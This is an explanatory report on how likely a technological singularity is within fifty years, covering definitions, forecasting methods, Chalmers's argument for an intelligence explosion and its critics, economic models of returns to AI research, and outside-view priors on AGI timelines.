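# Whether the singularity is likely within fifty years, and what the estimates rest on

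## What the question asks, and how to read a forecast

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machines surpass human intelligence in every area and then drive technical change faster than people can follow. The idea dates from the 1950s and for decades appeared mostly in essays and science fiction, but by 2026 planners had taken it up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes the timing of human-level AI as an active concern of strategy and policy. It also finds that much of the apparent disagreement over dates arises because forecasters are predicting different things, although people who share definitions and data still disagree considerably.

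### Meanings of the word

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

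In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, stressed that superhuman intelligence would limit what people could predict. He described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He quoted an earlier remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, but he thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. Vinge regarded superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb. He allowed that computer networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology, as well as AI, might produce minds beyond the human level.

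The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) emphasized speed in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He described the singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expected people to merge with their machines during this period. He wrote that growth rates "will still be finite", but so extreme that the change would look like a break in history.

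Economists have described these pictures in terms of growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every moment, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a definite date. They read Kurzweil as expecting the first and Vinge the second.

A simple equation can produce a Type II explosion. Suppose the level of technology, A, grows at the rate dA/dt = A². Each doubling of A then takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Any exponent above 1 also fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time, while an exponent of exactly 1 gives ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally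 long.

People can use the equation without believing that anything will become infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this family to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population was still finite on that date. Researchers who now apply similar equations to AI software treat the infinite point as the place where their model breaks down.

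As a working definition, the singularity is the arrival of AI that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual work, followed by much faster technical change than before. The level of intelligence in this definition comes from Good and Vinge, and the speed of change comes from Kurzweil. For the singularity to happen, AI must first reach the general human level and then go well beyond it, with technical progress speeding up as it does.

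This definition requires less than either of the economists' explosions. A large and lasting jump in the pace of discovery would satisfy it, even if the pace then levelled off. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek include a jump of that kind among the outcomes that standard growth models permit. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to over two per cent a year. The definition refers to technical change instead of economic output because the two can diverge. If physical tasks remain essential to production, as Aghion, Jones and Jones think they plainly are, a vast improvement in thinking alone might raise output only modestly.

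Good treated the second link as a consequence of the first, but economists have since disagreed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates two conditions that people tend to confuse when they talk about "recursive self-improvement" (AI improving AI). The first is that AI can do research and development as well as human researchers at the same cost. The second is that AI progress then keeps accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing hardware. AI could meet the first condition and fail the second, because new ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, or because research may stall for lack of data or computing power for experiments. The paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for abilities that go to infinity in finite time. This report uses the term in its more common, looser sense of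 a feedback loop in which each round of improvement comes sooner than the last.

### The ladder of milestones

Most forecasters ask about milestones that are easier to define, rather than about the singularity by name. Four technical terms recur in their questions. Training is the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a body of data or earn high scores. Computation, or "compute", is the processing needed to train and run a model, and the term can also mean the hardware that does it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

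| Milestone | What it requires | Relation to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches skilled humans across most intellectual work | Precedes it; completes the first link |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Roughly, an AI company would do better with only automated researchers than with only the best human ones | Precedes it; could set off the second link |
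| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Meets the intelligence condition, and adds physical work and cost |
| Full automation of labour | Engineers could build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | As for HLMI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks | Counts, once much faster technical change follows |
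| Superintelligence | AI is far better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task | Counts, once much faster technical change follows |

A singularity requires more than AGI, because matching human abilities is only the first step. A world with millions of tireless artificial professionals would be strange, but their abilities might still stay near the human range for decades.

The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) falls short for a different reason. It covers only one profession, the one that builds AI. The milestone comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also forecasts TED-AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on that forecast, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the remaining milestones to follow fast, since a company with an automated researcher would use it to build better systems. A reader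 who accepts this will treat a date for SAR as nearly a date for the singularity, but one persuaded by Cunningham and colleagues that this feedback loop may gradually stop will want a separate estimate of the time between the two.

HLMI and full automation of labour have the opposite problem. Both include physical work, and both require machines to be cheaper than people. Neither milestone can be reached until a machine can fit pipes for less than a plumber charges, but research in mathematics or chip design doesn't require such a machine. The singularity could therefore arrive before HLMI, and a late date for full automation is weak evidence against an early singularity. Wording also matters, since AI researchers answering a survey put the two milestones decades apart, although the definitions look almost equivalent.

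The labels also have no fixed meanings. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI in circulation, from doing most economically valuable work to automating science. They themselves describe HLMI sometimes as machines that outperform humans at every task and sometimes as machines that carry out most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar. They also distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. They note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

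### Dates, medians and yearly chances

The fifty-year window runs from the end of 2026 to the end of 2076. Anything that meets the definition in that window counts, whether early or late.

A forecaster who is honest about uncertainty gives a probability distribution, which spreads the probability over many years and leaves some for "never". Equations like the one above yield a single date, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* objects that such a date doesn't show how uncertain it is. The usual summary of a distribution is its median, the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. A median of 2050 implies that the probability for the whole fifty-year window is above one half, but not how far above. A median of 2090 implies that it is below one half, though it could still be 40%.

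Another way to express the same beliefs is the annual hazard, which is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. Suppose the hazard is 1.4% every year. The chance of getting through one year without a singularity is then 0.986, and the chance of getting through fifty is 0.986 to the fiftieth power, or about 0.49. Even this small yearly chance therefore gives roughly a 50% chance of a singularity within fifty years. Adding 1.4% fifty times would give 70%, which is too high because each year's hazard applies only if no singularity has happened before then. Anyone who puts the fifty-year probability at 10% implies an average hazard of about 0.2% a year.

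The mode, or single most likely year, can be far from the median. With a constant hazard and a median fifty years away, the most likely year is still the next one, because the event can happen in a later year only if it hasn't happened before then. Confusion between mode and median arose over *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

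Few people who study the subject think the hazard is constant. A forecaster might expect current methods either to succeed soon or to stall, and so give 10% a year for ten years and 1% a year for the next forty. Her median falls in the seventh year, and her probability for the full fifty years is 77%. If the first ten years pass without a singularity, her probability for the remaining forty drops to 33%, below the 43% that a constant 1.4% a year would still give. Early medians and high fifty-year probabilities often go together, but the fifty-year probability depends heavily on what the forecaster expects if current methods stall.

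Many forecasts are also conditional. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". To get an unconditional figure, a reader has to estimate the chance of a slowdown and the chance of the event if one occurs. If, for illustration, the event has a 60% chance without a slowdown and 20% with one, and a slowdown is 30% likely, the overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. The condition matters here because Lifland and colleagues were themselves urging companies to pause. It matters less over fifty years than over one, because a pause of a few years would delay the event, but not necessarily past 2076.

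### Multiplying the steps

The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed a way to get from these pieces to a probability for the whole. His essay *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, which predates his 2011 book *Reinventing Discovery*, divides Vinge's story into three events. In event A, people build computers of at least human intelligence within a hundred years. In event B, those computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence until it is far beyond ours. Event C is the resulting transformation of the world, which is the singularity proper. C cannot happen without B, nor B without A, so

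p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B).

Event A is the first link of the working definition, and B and C together are the second. Nielsen asked what range of values a reasonable person could defend for each factor, without arguing for particular ones, given how little anyone understood about brains or intelligence and how reliably people overrate their own certainty. (In a 1960 experiment he cites, people who were completely sure they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.) Someone who put p(A) at 0.01 would be claiming a deep insight into why machines cannot think, and someone who put it at 0.99 would be ruling out every unknown obstacle, including a collapse of civilisation.

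| | p(A) | p(B given A) | p(C given B) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest reasonable range | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.2% to 73% |
| Moderate range | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 1% to 51% |

Nielsen was most struck by the low end. A sceptic who takes the most pessimistic defensible view of all three steps still gets a probability of one in 500, which Nielsen thought high enough to make the singularity a serious possibility.

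One reader of the essay pointed out a weakness in the method, which is that any step can be split. If an extra event is added between B and C and each half is given the same range of 0.2 to 0.9, the range for that part of the chain becomes 0.04 to 0.81, although nothing about the world has changed. Nielsen replied that the equation is an identity, so a correct split doesn't change the product. That is true, but the reader was right that using the same range for every step makes the result depend on the number of steps. If a forecaster caps every step at 0.9 out of modesty, a chain of three steps can reach 73%, but a chain of ten can reach only 35%. Long lists of necessary conditions make almost anything look improbable unless the forecaster is willing to give some steps a probability of 0.98 or 0.99.

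When the window is fifty years instead of Nielsen's hundred, each factor must still be conditional on the one before it, so that a person who doubts B mainly because she doubts A doesn't count the same doubt twice. The whole chain must also finish by the end of 2076, so human-level AI in 2040 leaves much more time for the later steps than human-level AI in 2070. Nielsen's ranges reflect ignorance, and narrowing them takes evidence about each step separately. Computing power and measured trends in AI models are mostly relevant to p(A), while p(B given A) depends on whether machine intelligence can pass the human level and keep improving itself.

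## The theoretical case for superhuman AI and runaway improvement

Good stated the case for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences. Chalmers (2010) rebuilt it as a numbered argument in *The Singularity*, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must say which step fails. Critics have since attacked the steps one by one, and economists who model self-improvement are in effect trying to measure the step that Chalmers defended least.

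### The argument in four lines

Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, distinguishes three levels of ability. "AI", in his usage, is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
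3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps an intelligent system, human or artificial, from using its ability to build other intelligent systems. Examples include war, disaster, lack of interest and a deliberate ban. Chalmers thought the last two were the most likely. His conclusion is about what people and machines will be able to do, and leaves open whether they will choose to do it.

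Chalmers's timescales are deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although he thought "within years" would be reasonable for the later steps. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere above one half. So even if his argument is sound, the singularity might not happen by the end of 2076. However, AI++ is a higher standard than a singularity requires.

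### Reaching the human level

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first relies on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. If the brain is a machine and engineers will one day be able to emulate it, then they will be able to build AI. The second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster.

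Some thinkers deny that a computer could ever match a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that such processes would still be mechanical, so Penrose's argument doesn't rule out building a device that uses them. The philosopher John Searle objected that an emulated brain might behave intelligently and yet have no mind. This makes little difference to a forecast, because a machine that designs better chips changes the world whether or not it understands them, and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. He considers the most important remaining objection to be that something nonphysical helps to control behaviour and that nobody could copy it, but he finds little evidence for this.

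Both arguments make a good case that human-level machines are possible, but neither shows that such machines are near. Evolution had a very long time and perhaps a lot of luck. Emulation requires knowledge of the brain that neuroscientists were far from having in 2010. AI has since advanced mainly through machine learning, which Chalmers listed as one of several possible routes, so the measured progress of learning systems now matters more to the first premise than either of his arguments.

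The two critics who have written most directly against the singularity do not contest this premise. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, predicted superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years (2046 to 2056). Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. Both concentrate on what happens afterwards.

### Going beyond it

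The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Some methods have no obvious room for improvement. Parents create human-level intelligence, but as Chalmers observes, getting better at reproduction would not make their children geniuses. Similarly, improving a brain emulation only makes it a closer copy of the brain. But the makers of a learning system can usually extend its training or improve its algorithm. If they reach human-level intelligence this way, they should soon surpass it, unless humans are already as intelligent as anything can be.

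Walsh replies that intelligence may have limits, as the speed of a moving object does, and that nobody knows how far above human intelligence they lie. He adds that some problems are beyond any computer, however fast. Both points are correct, but they barely weaken this premise. Human scientists face the same limits of computation and still achieve a lot with approximate methods, and it would be an odd coincidence if evolution had brought human intelligence close to the upper limit.

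His more serious objection, about "meta-intelligence", is that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. When Walsh wrote, deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks) had greatly advanced speech and image recognition, but human researchers had made every improvement to the method itself. The objection undermines the third premise, which requires machines to do the improving, but not the second, which allows people to do it.

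The evidence on this point has changed since 2016. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. In one early demonstration, an automated system proposed research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. GPT-6 still failed some research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days. Skill at tasks and skill at improving AI now overlap a good deal, though not completely.

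Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be a tipping point. The two sides differ less on this than they seem to, because Chalmers allows that a system well below the human level could start the process if it were good enough at improving itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a more exact condition. Runaway improvement begins when a gain in research ability adds more to future productivity than the rising difficulty of research takes away, and no particular level of intelligence guarantees this. A human-level machine might therefore fail to start the process, as Walsh suspects, but the process could also begin before machines match people in every area.

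### The proportionality thesis

The argument for the third premise starts with the first AI+, which is more intelligent than its makers by some margin. If it is better at designing AI by a matching margin, it can build a successor that exceeds it by at least as much. The successor can do the same, and enough rounds of this produce AI++. The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

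If the thesis fails, endless improvement can add up to very little. For example, if the first generation improves by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on forever, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

Chalmers gives little support for the proportionality thesis. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it cannot show that high returns last through many rounds of improvement. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms are right, and the thesis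 needs better evidence than this comparison.

Thorstad's case against rapid growth is uneven. He argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling oil reservoirs. The best circuits held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic, since a fixed gap in points means a fixed ratio in the odds of winning. Walsh, also a sceptic, concedes that exponential growth in intelligence looks linear on a logarithmic scale. Finding out whether improvement feeds on itself requires measuring how much research better machines get done, which test scores don't measure.

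Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If nine-tenths of a process can run arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth cannot speed up, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Such a limit would rule out the growth curve he mainly attacks, a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. It wouldn't rule out every singularity, though, because research running at ten times its former pace would fit five decades of work into five years.

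*Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author, builds on this difference by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the usual objections are far less damaging to the weak version. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on the same criticisms, likewise describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but a short burst of important self-improvement as credible. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence is fair for predictions of growth over many orders of magnitude, but predicting only a large and lasting jump in the pace of research requires less evidence.

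### Several abilities instead of one

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity even in people, let alone one that could rank a person and a computer program on the same scale. Chalmers therefore restates the argument without assuming that it is. His version requires an ability, G, such that systems with more G are at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. People must also be able to create a system with more G than they have. Finally, there must be another ability that matters, H, which rises once G has risen far enough. If G is programming ability and H is scientific reasoning, an explosion in programming ability would also improve scientific reasoning.

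This version removes the doubt about general intelligence but still has to show that G and H are connected. Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which the connection fails. In their model, AI has "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so they can accelerate while the broad ones lag for lack of suitable data. Such a gap is plausible because AI systems can learn quickly where they can check their own attempts. Chan and colleagues contrast coding and mathematics, where checking is fast, with biology, where progress may have to wait for slow, noisy or expensive experiments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which examines the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, raises the related possibility that self-improvement soon stalls because methods for judging new systems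 cannot expand fast enough while remaining good enough.

An AI system might improve AI software extraordinarily quickly but still be mediocre at medicine or management, which would fall short of a singularity. Chalmers partly answers this objection by arguing that the system need not be good at those tasks itself if it becomes good at building systems that are. For example, a system with superhuman skill at AI research could work on AI's weaknesses in medicine, although it might still have to wait for clinical data.

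### The mathematics of feedback

The proportionality thesis says "always", and no one can test that. Economists replace it with a number that they can at least try to estimate. Let S stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research that AI systems can do on a fixed stock of computers. Let R be the total research effort that has gone into the software so far, and suppose that

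S = R^r.

Each time cumulative effort doubles, S doubles r times, and r is the returns parameter. Now suppose that AI does all the research. Effort then accumulates in proportion to S, and in suitable units dR/dt = S. Together the two equations give a growth rate for software of

(1/S) dS/dt = r × S^(1 − 1/r).

When r is above 1, the exponent on the right is positive, so growth speeds up as software improves. When r is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows down. When r is exactly 1, software grows exponentially at a constant rate.

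If r = 2, researchers must multiply cumulative effort by the square root of two, or about 1.41, to double S. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much new effort as the one before, but the AI systems supplying the effort are twice as productive. Each doubling thus takes 1.41 divided by 2, or about 0.71, times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about eight and a half months and the third takes six. The infinite series of doublings takes about 3.4 years in total.

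With r = 0.7, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2.69 for each doubling. Dividing by 2, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last. If the first again takes a year, the tenth takes more than fourteen. All ten take about 53 years and make the software a thousand times more efficient with no new computers. People often say that self-improvement "fizzles" in this case, but the word can mislead over a fifty-year window.

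Chalmers quotes an early and more extreme version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 1996, Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed would double every two years of work, as experienced by the researchers. Once the researchers are machines, each doubling takes half as much calendar time as the last. In the equation, this amounts to an infinite r, because new ideas never get harder to find.

The equation rests on two strong assumptions. One is that doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research. A reader of *Rebooting the singularity* objected that identical copies of one AI would share the same blind spots, whereas human researchers bring different ideas and training. One of its authors replied that copies of a talented engineer could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates. The objection probably holds to some extent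 with millions of copies. Standard models can account for it with a separate parameter that reduces the value of parallel effort.

The other assumption is that r stays constant. It can't stay constant forever, because no algorithm can be infinitely efficient. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore includes a ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point. Cunningham and colleagues describe smaller limits that would produce "growth spurts" instead. If a piece of code already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency, and further progress depends on other parts of the system where AI may help less.

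### Estimates of r

Research gets harder in almost every field that economists have examined. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated how much research it took to sustain Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad makes this finding central to his case and adds others, including a fall in drug approvals. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

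Ideas would get harder to find, but that alone doesn't stop an explosion. In the semiconductor figures, research effort rose about eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold. Chips got much harder to improve, but they improved so much that a research workforce growing in proportion to chip performance would have more than kept up. There was no runaway because the research was done by people, whose numbers grew slowly, and because better chips also needed new factories. For the American economy as a whole, however, Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32, well below the threshold.

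Whether AI software resembles chips or the general economy is therefore an empirical question. The best data on any kind of software come from computer chess. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, studied the leading open-source chess program Stockfish in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Stockfish's developers test every proposed change, so Epoch used the number of tests to measure research effort. To measure output, it converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be somewhat above 1.

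Epoch had much less data for four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), linear programming and programs that solve logic problems. For each, it had only one average growth rate for efficiency and a count of the authors publishing relevant papers. All four median estimates were above 1, but none significantly so. With data this sparse, the estimate can depend heavily on the method. A draft of *Rebooting the singularity* gave 1.51 for linear programming, while a table in Epoch's full paper gave a median of 1.08. When a reader pointed this out, the author acknowledged the error and explained that he had meant to use the paper's simpler calculation, which he trusted more than its elaborate one.

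More recent work on AI itself gives higher estimates of r. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Ho and Whitfill with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. Under the simple equation, this time depends heavily on r. If software efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research, progress becomes ten times faster after 1.7 years with r at 1.9, but only after almost five years with r at 1.2.

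One can also estimate r for AI research as a whole by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which gives an r of exactly 1. But the estimates they collect for software progress differ widely. Growth of 2.5 times a year would give an r of about 0.8, and ten times a year would give 2.1. Research effort is also hard to measure, because companies don't publish how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems.

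| What researchers measured | r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| American economy as a whole (Bloom and colleagues) | 0.32 | 4.4 |
| Stockfish chess program (Epoch AI) | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| AI research as a whole (rates collected by Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.8 to 2.1 | 1.15 to 0.70 |
| Three subfields of AI research (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.89 to 0.72 |
| Transistors on a chip, 1971–2014 (from the figures of Bloom and colleagues) | about 5 | 0.57 |

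Based on these estimates, r for AI software is somewhat more likely than not to be above 1. But the estimates all come from periods when human researchers did the work and computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from better hardware.

The feedback can also become self-sustaining before AI does all the research, if each improvement raises research productivity enough. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. When software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient, AI gains roughly 6.5 points on the index. With r equal to 1, the feedback sustains itself if each point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. They estimate from engineers' reported speed-ups that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared,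 and they see signs that it is rising. But the threshold depends on r. If r were 2.1, the threshold would be about 7%, and the feedback would already be self-sustaining.

### Whether thinking can replace computation

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If AI automates research while the stock of hardware stays fixed, only the thinking becomes abundant. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. Above 1, the inputs are good substitutes, and a large enough supply of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarce limits progress. At zero, researchers need both in fixed proportions, so extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

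Suppose the elasticity is one half and thinking and computation start out equally important. Ten times as much thinking then raises total research effort by a factor of 1.8, and no amount of thinking can raise it beyond 2. Under such a limit, a feedback process that would otherwise run away soon stalls. An elasticity of exactly 1 is less restrictive, since a thousandfold increase in thinking still gives ten times as much research effort if computation carries two-thirds of the weight. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a proposal for new studies, uses that two-thirds weight and finds that it cuts effective returns about threefold, to below 1.

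*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to measure the elasticity. It examines how OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power as relative prices changed. In the baseline model, thinking and computation are strong substitutes. But an idea that works in a small experiment can fail in a large model. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments by the size of the largest current models, which grow every year, they found an elasticity of about zero. The same data therefore suggest that limited computing power would either hardly slow an intelligence explosion or prevent one, depending on whether research needs full-scale experiments.

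Better research methods might reduce that need. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already draw some conclusions about large models from very small ones, and that further work could plausibly improve this. They regard the evidence as mixed, which seems right. Wages and research computing are hard to reconstruct from public information, and even good data on past choices might not show what a company would do with millions of AI researchers and the same number of chips. Experiments could show more, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation and comparing what they achieve.

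Human work, like computation, may be an input that AI thinking can't fully replace. If people must still do some research tasks, their time limits how fast research can advance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating two kinds of progress. Gains in efficiency let the same chips do more of the tasks that AI can already perform, while gains in capability shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. When the tasks complement one another, the human tasks eventually limit what efficiency alone can achieve, so a lasting acceleration requires capability to keep growing too. Training also slows progress, because a single large run can last three months or more, and the new model, however capable, can't help with research until the run is finished.

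### Growing hardware and the missing date

Most of this debate concerns a software-only explosion, in which AI progress speeds up greatly within months or a few years while the stock of chips hardly changes. The case for a singularity within fifty years is easier to make, because hardware will not stay fixed until 2076. Cunningham and colleagues describe a wider feedback loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which in turn produce better AI. Epoch AI notes that accelerating growth from hardware and software together requires considerably weaker conditions than acceleration from software alone. New factories take years to build, but that delay matters much less over five decades than it does for a sudden jump. Physical and economic limits could still stop the wider process.

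The theory therefore supports different values of p(B given A), the chance of self-improvement once human-level AI exists, depending on the kind of improvement. An explosion through software alone within a year or two is uncertain, because r may be close to 1 and experiments may need more computation. Sustained improvement well past the human level over several decades is more probable, since it can continue even if r is below 1, as long as computing power keeps growing. Values of 0.1 or 0.2, at the low end of Nielsen's ranges, look too low for this slower improvement but are defensible for the infinite growth that Thorstad mainly argues against.

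None of these arguments supplies a date. The equation gives the length of each doubling relative to the first, but not how long the first will take or when AI will be able to do the research. Chalmers chose "within centuries" to be cautious, and neither his estimate for 2100 nor Walsh's forecast of 30 or 40 years follows from the arguments in their papers. The later AI takes over its own research, the more a singularity by the end of 2076 depends on the fast kind of explosion.

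## Estimates from past technologies and economic growth

Forecasters can also estimate a date without any theory of intelligence by looking at how similar things have gone in the past, which psychologists call taking the outside view. For AI, they can compare it with other ambitious technologies or use the long record of economic growth.

### AGI as one ambitious technology among many

Davidson (2021) wrote *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year AI became a research field. Every year she hears only how much effort people have put into AI and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson worked out how likely she should think AGI is by a given year. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.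 His probabilities therefore cover only the first step in the singularity, the arrival of human-level AI.

He began with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for repeated trials with an unknown chance of success. If each year of AI research is a trial and the first n trials have failed, the next has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. In 2020, after 64 failures, the rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also gives researchers starting in 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten, which is absurd for such a hard project.

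Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-trial chance of 1/X, where X comes from experience with comparable projects. He also had to decide how fast failures should lower the estimate. In the setting he mostly used, called one virtual success, the chance of success after n failures is

1/(X + n).

The chance that the next trial fails is then (X + n − 1)/(X + n), the chance that the one after it fails too is (X + n)/(X + n + 1), and so on. Multiplying m of these fractions cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

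m/(X − 1 + n + m).

By the end of 2026, n is 70, and the fifty-year window makes m equal to 50.

| First-trial chance | AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020 | AGI by the end of 2076, as seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 23% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 30% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 41% |

The estimate depends almost entirely on X, which Davidson chose by looking at four groups of comparable cases. He thought the most relevant group was technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He listed eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, then lowered the implied chance because the list leaves out failures. His cautious reading was a 25% chance within a century of effort, which makes X about 300. Famous mathematical conjectures are resolved at a rate of about one in 170 a year, but proving a theorem may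 have little in common with building AGI. Perhaps two developments in history changed work and society as much as AGI might, which suggests a chance below 1/130. The last group, technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, gives another upper limit, because a high first-trial chance for all of them would imply more technological revolutions per decade than anyone expects. Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak. He settled on a first-trial chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

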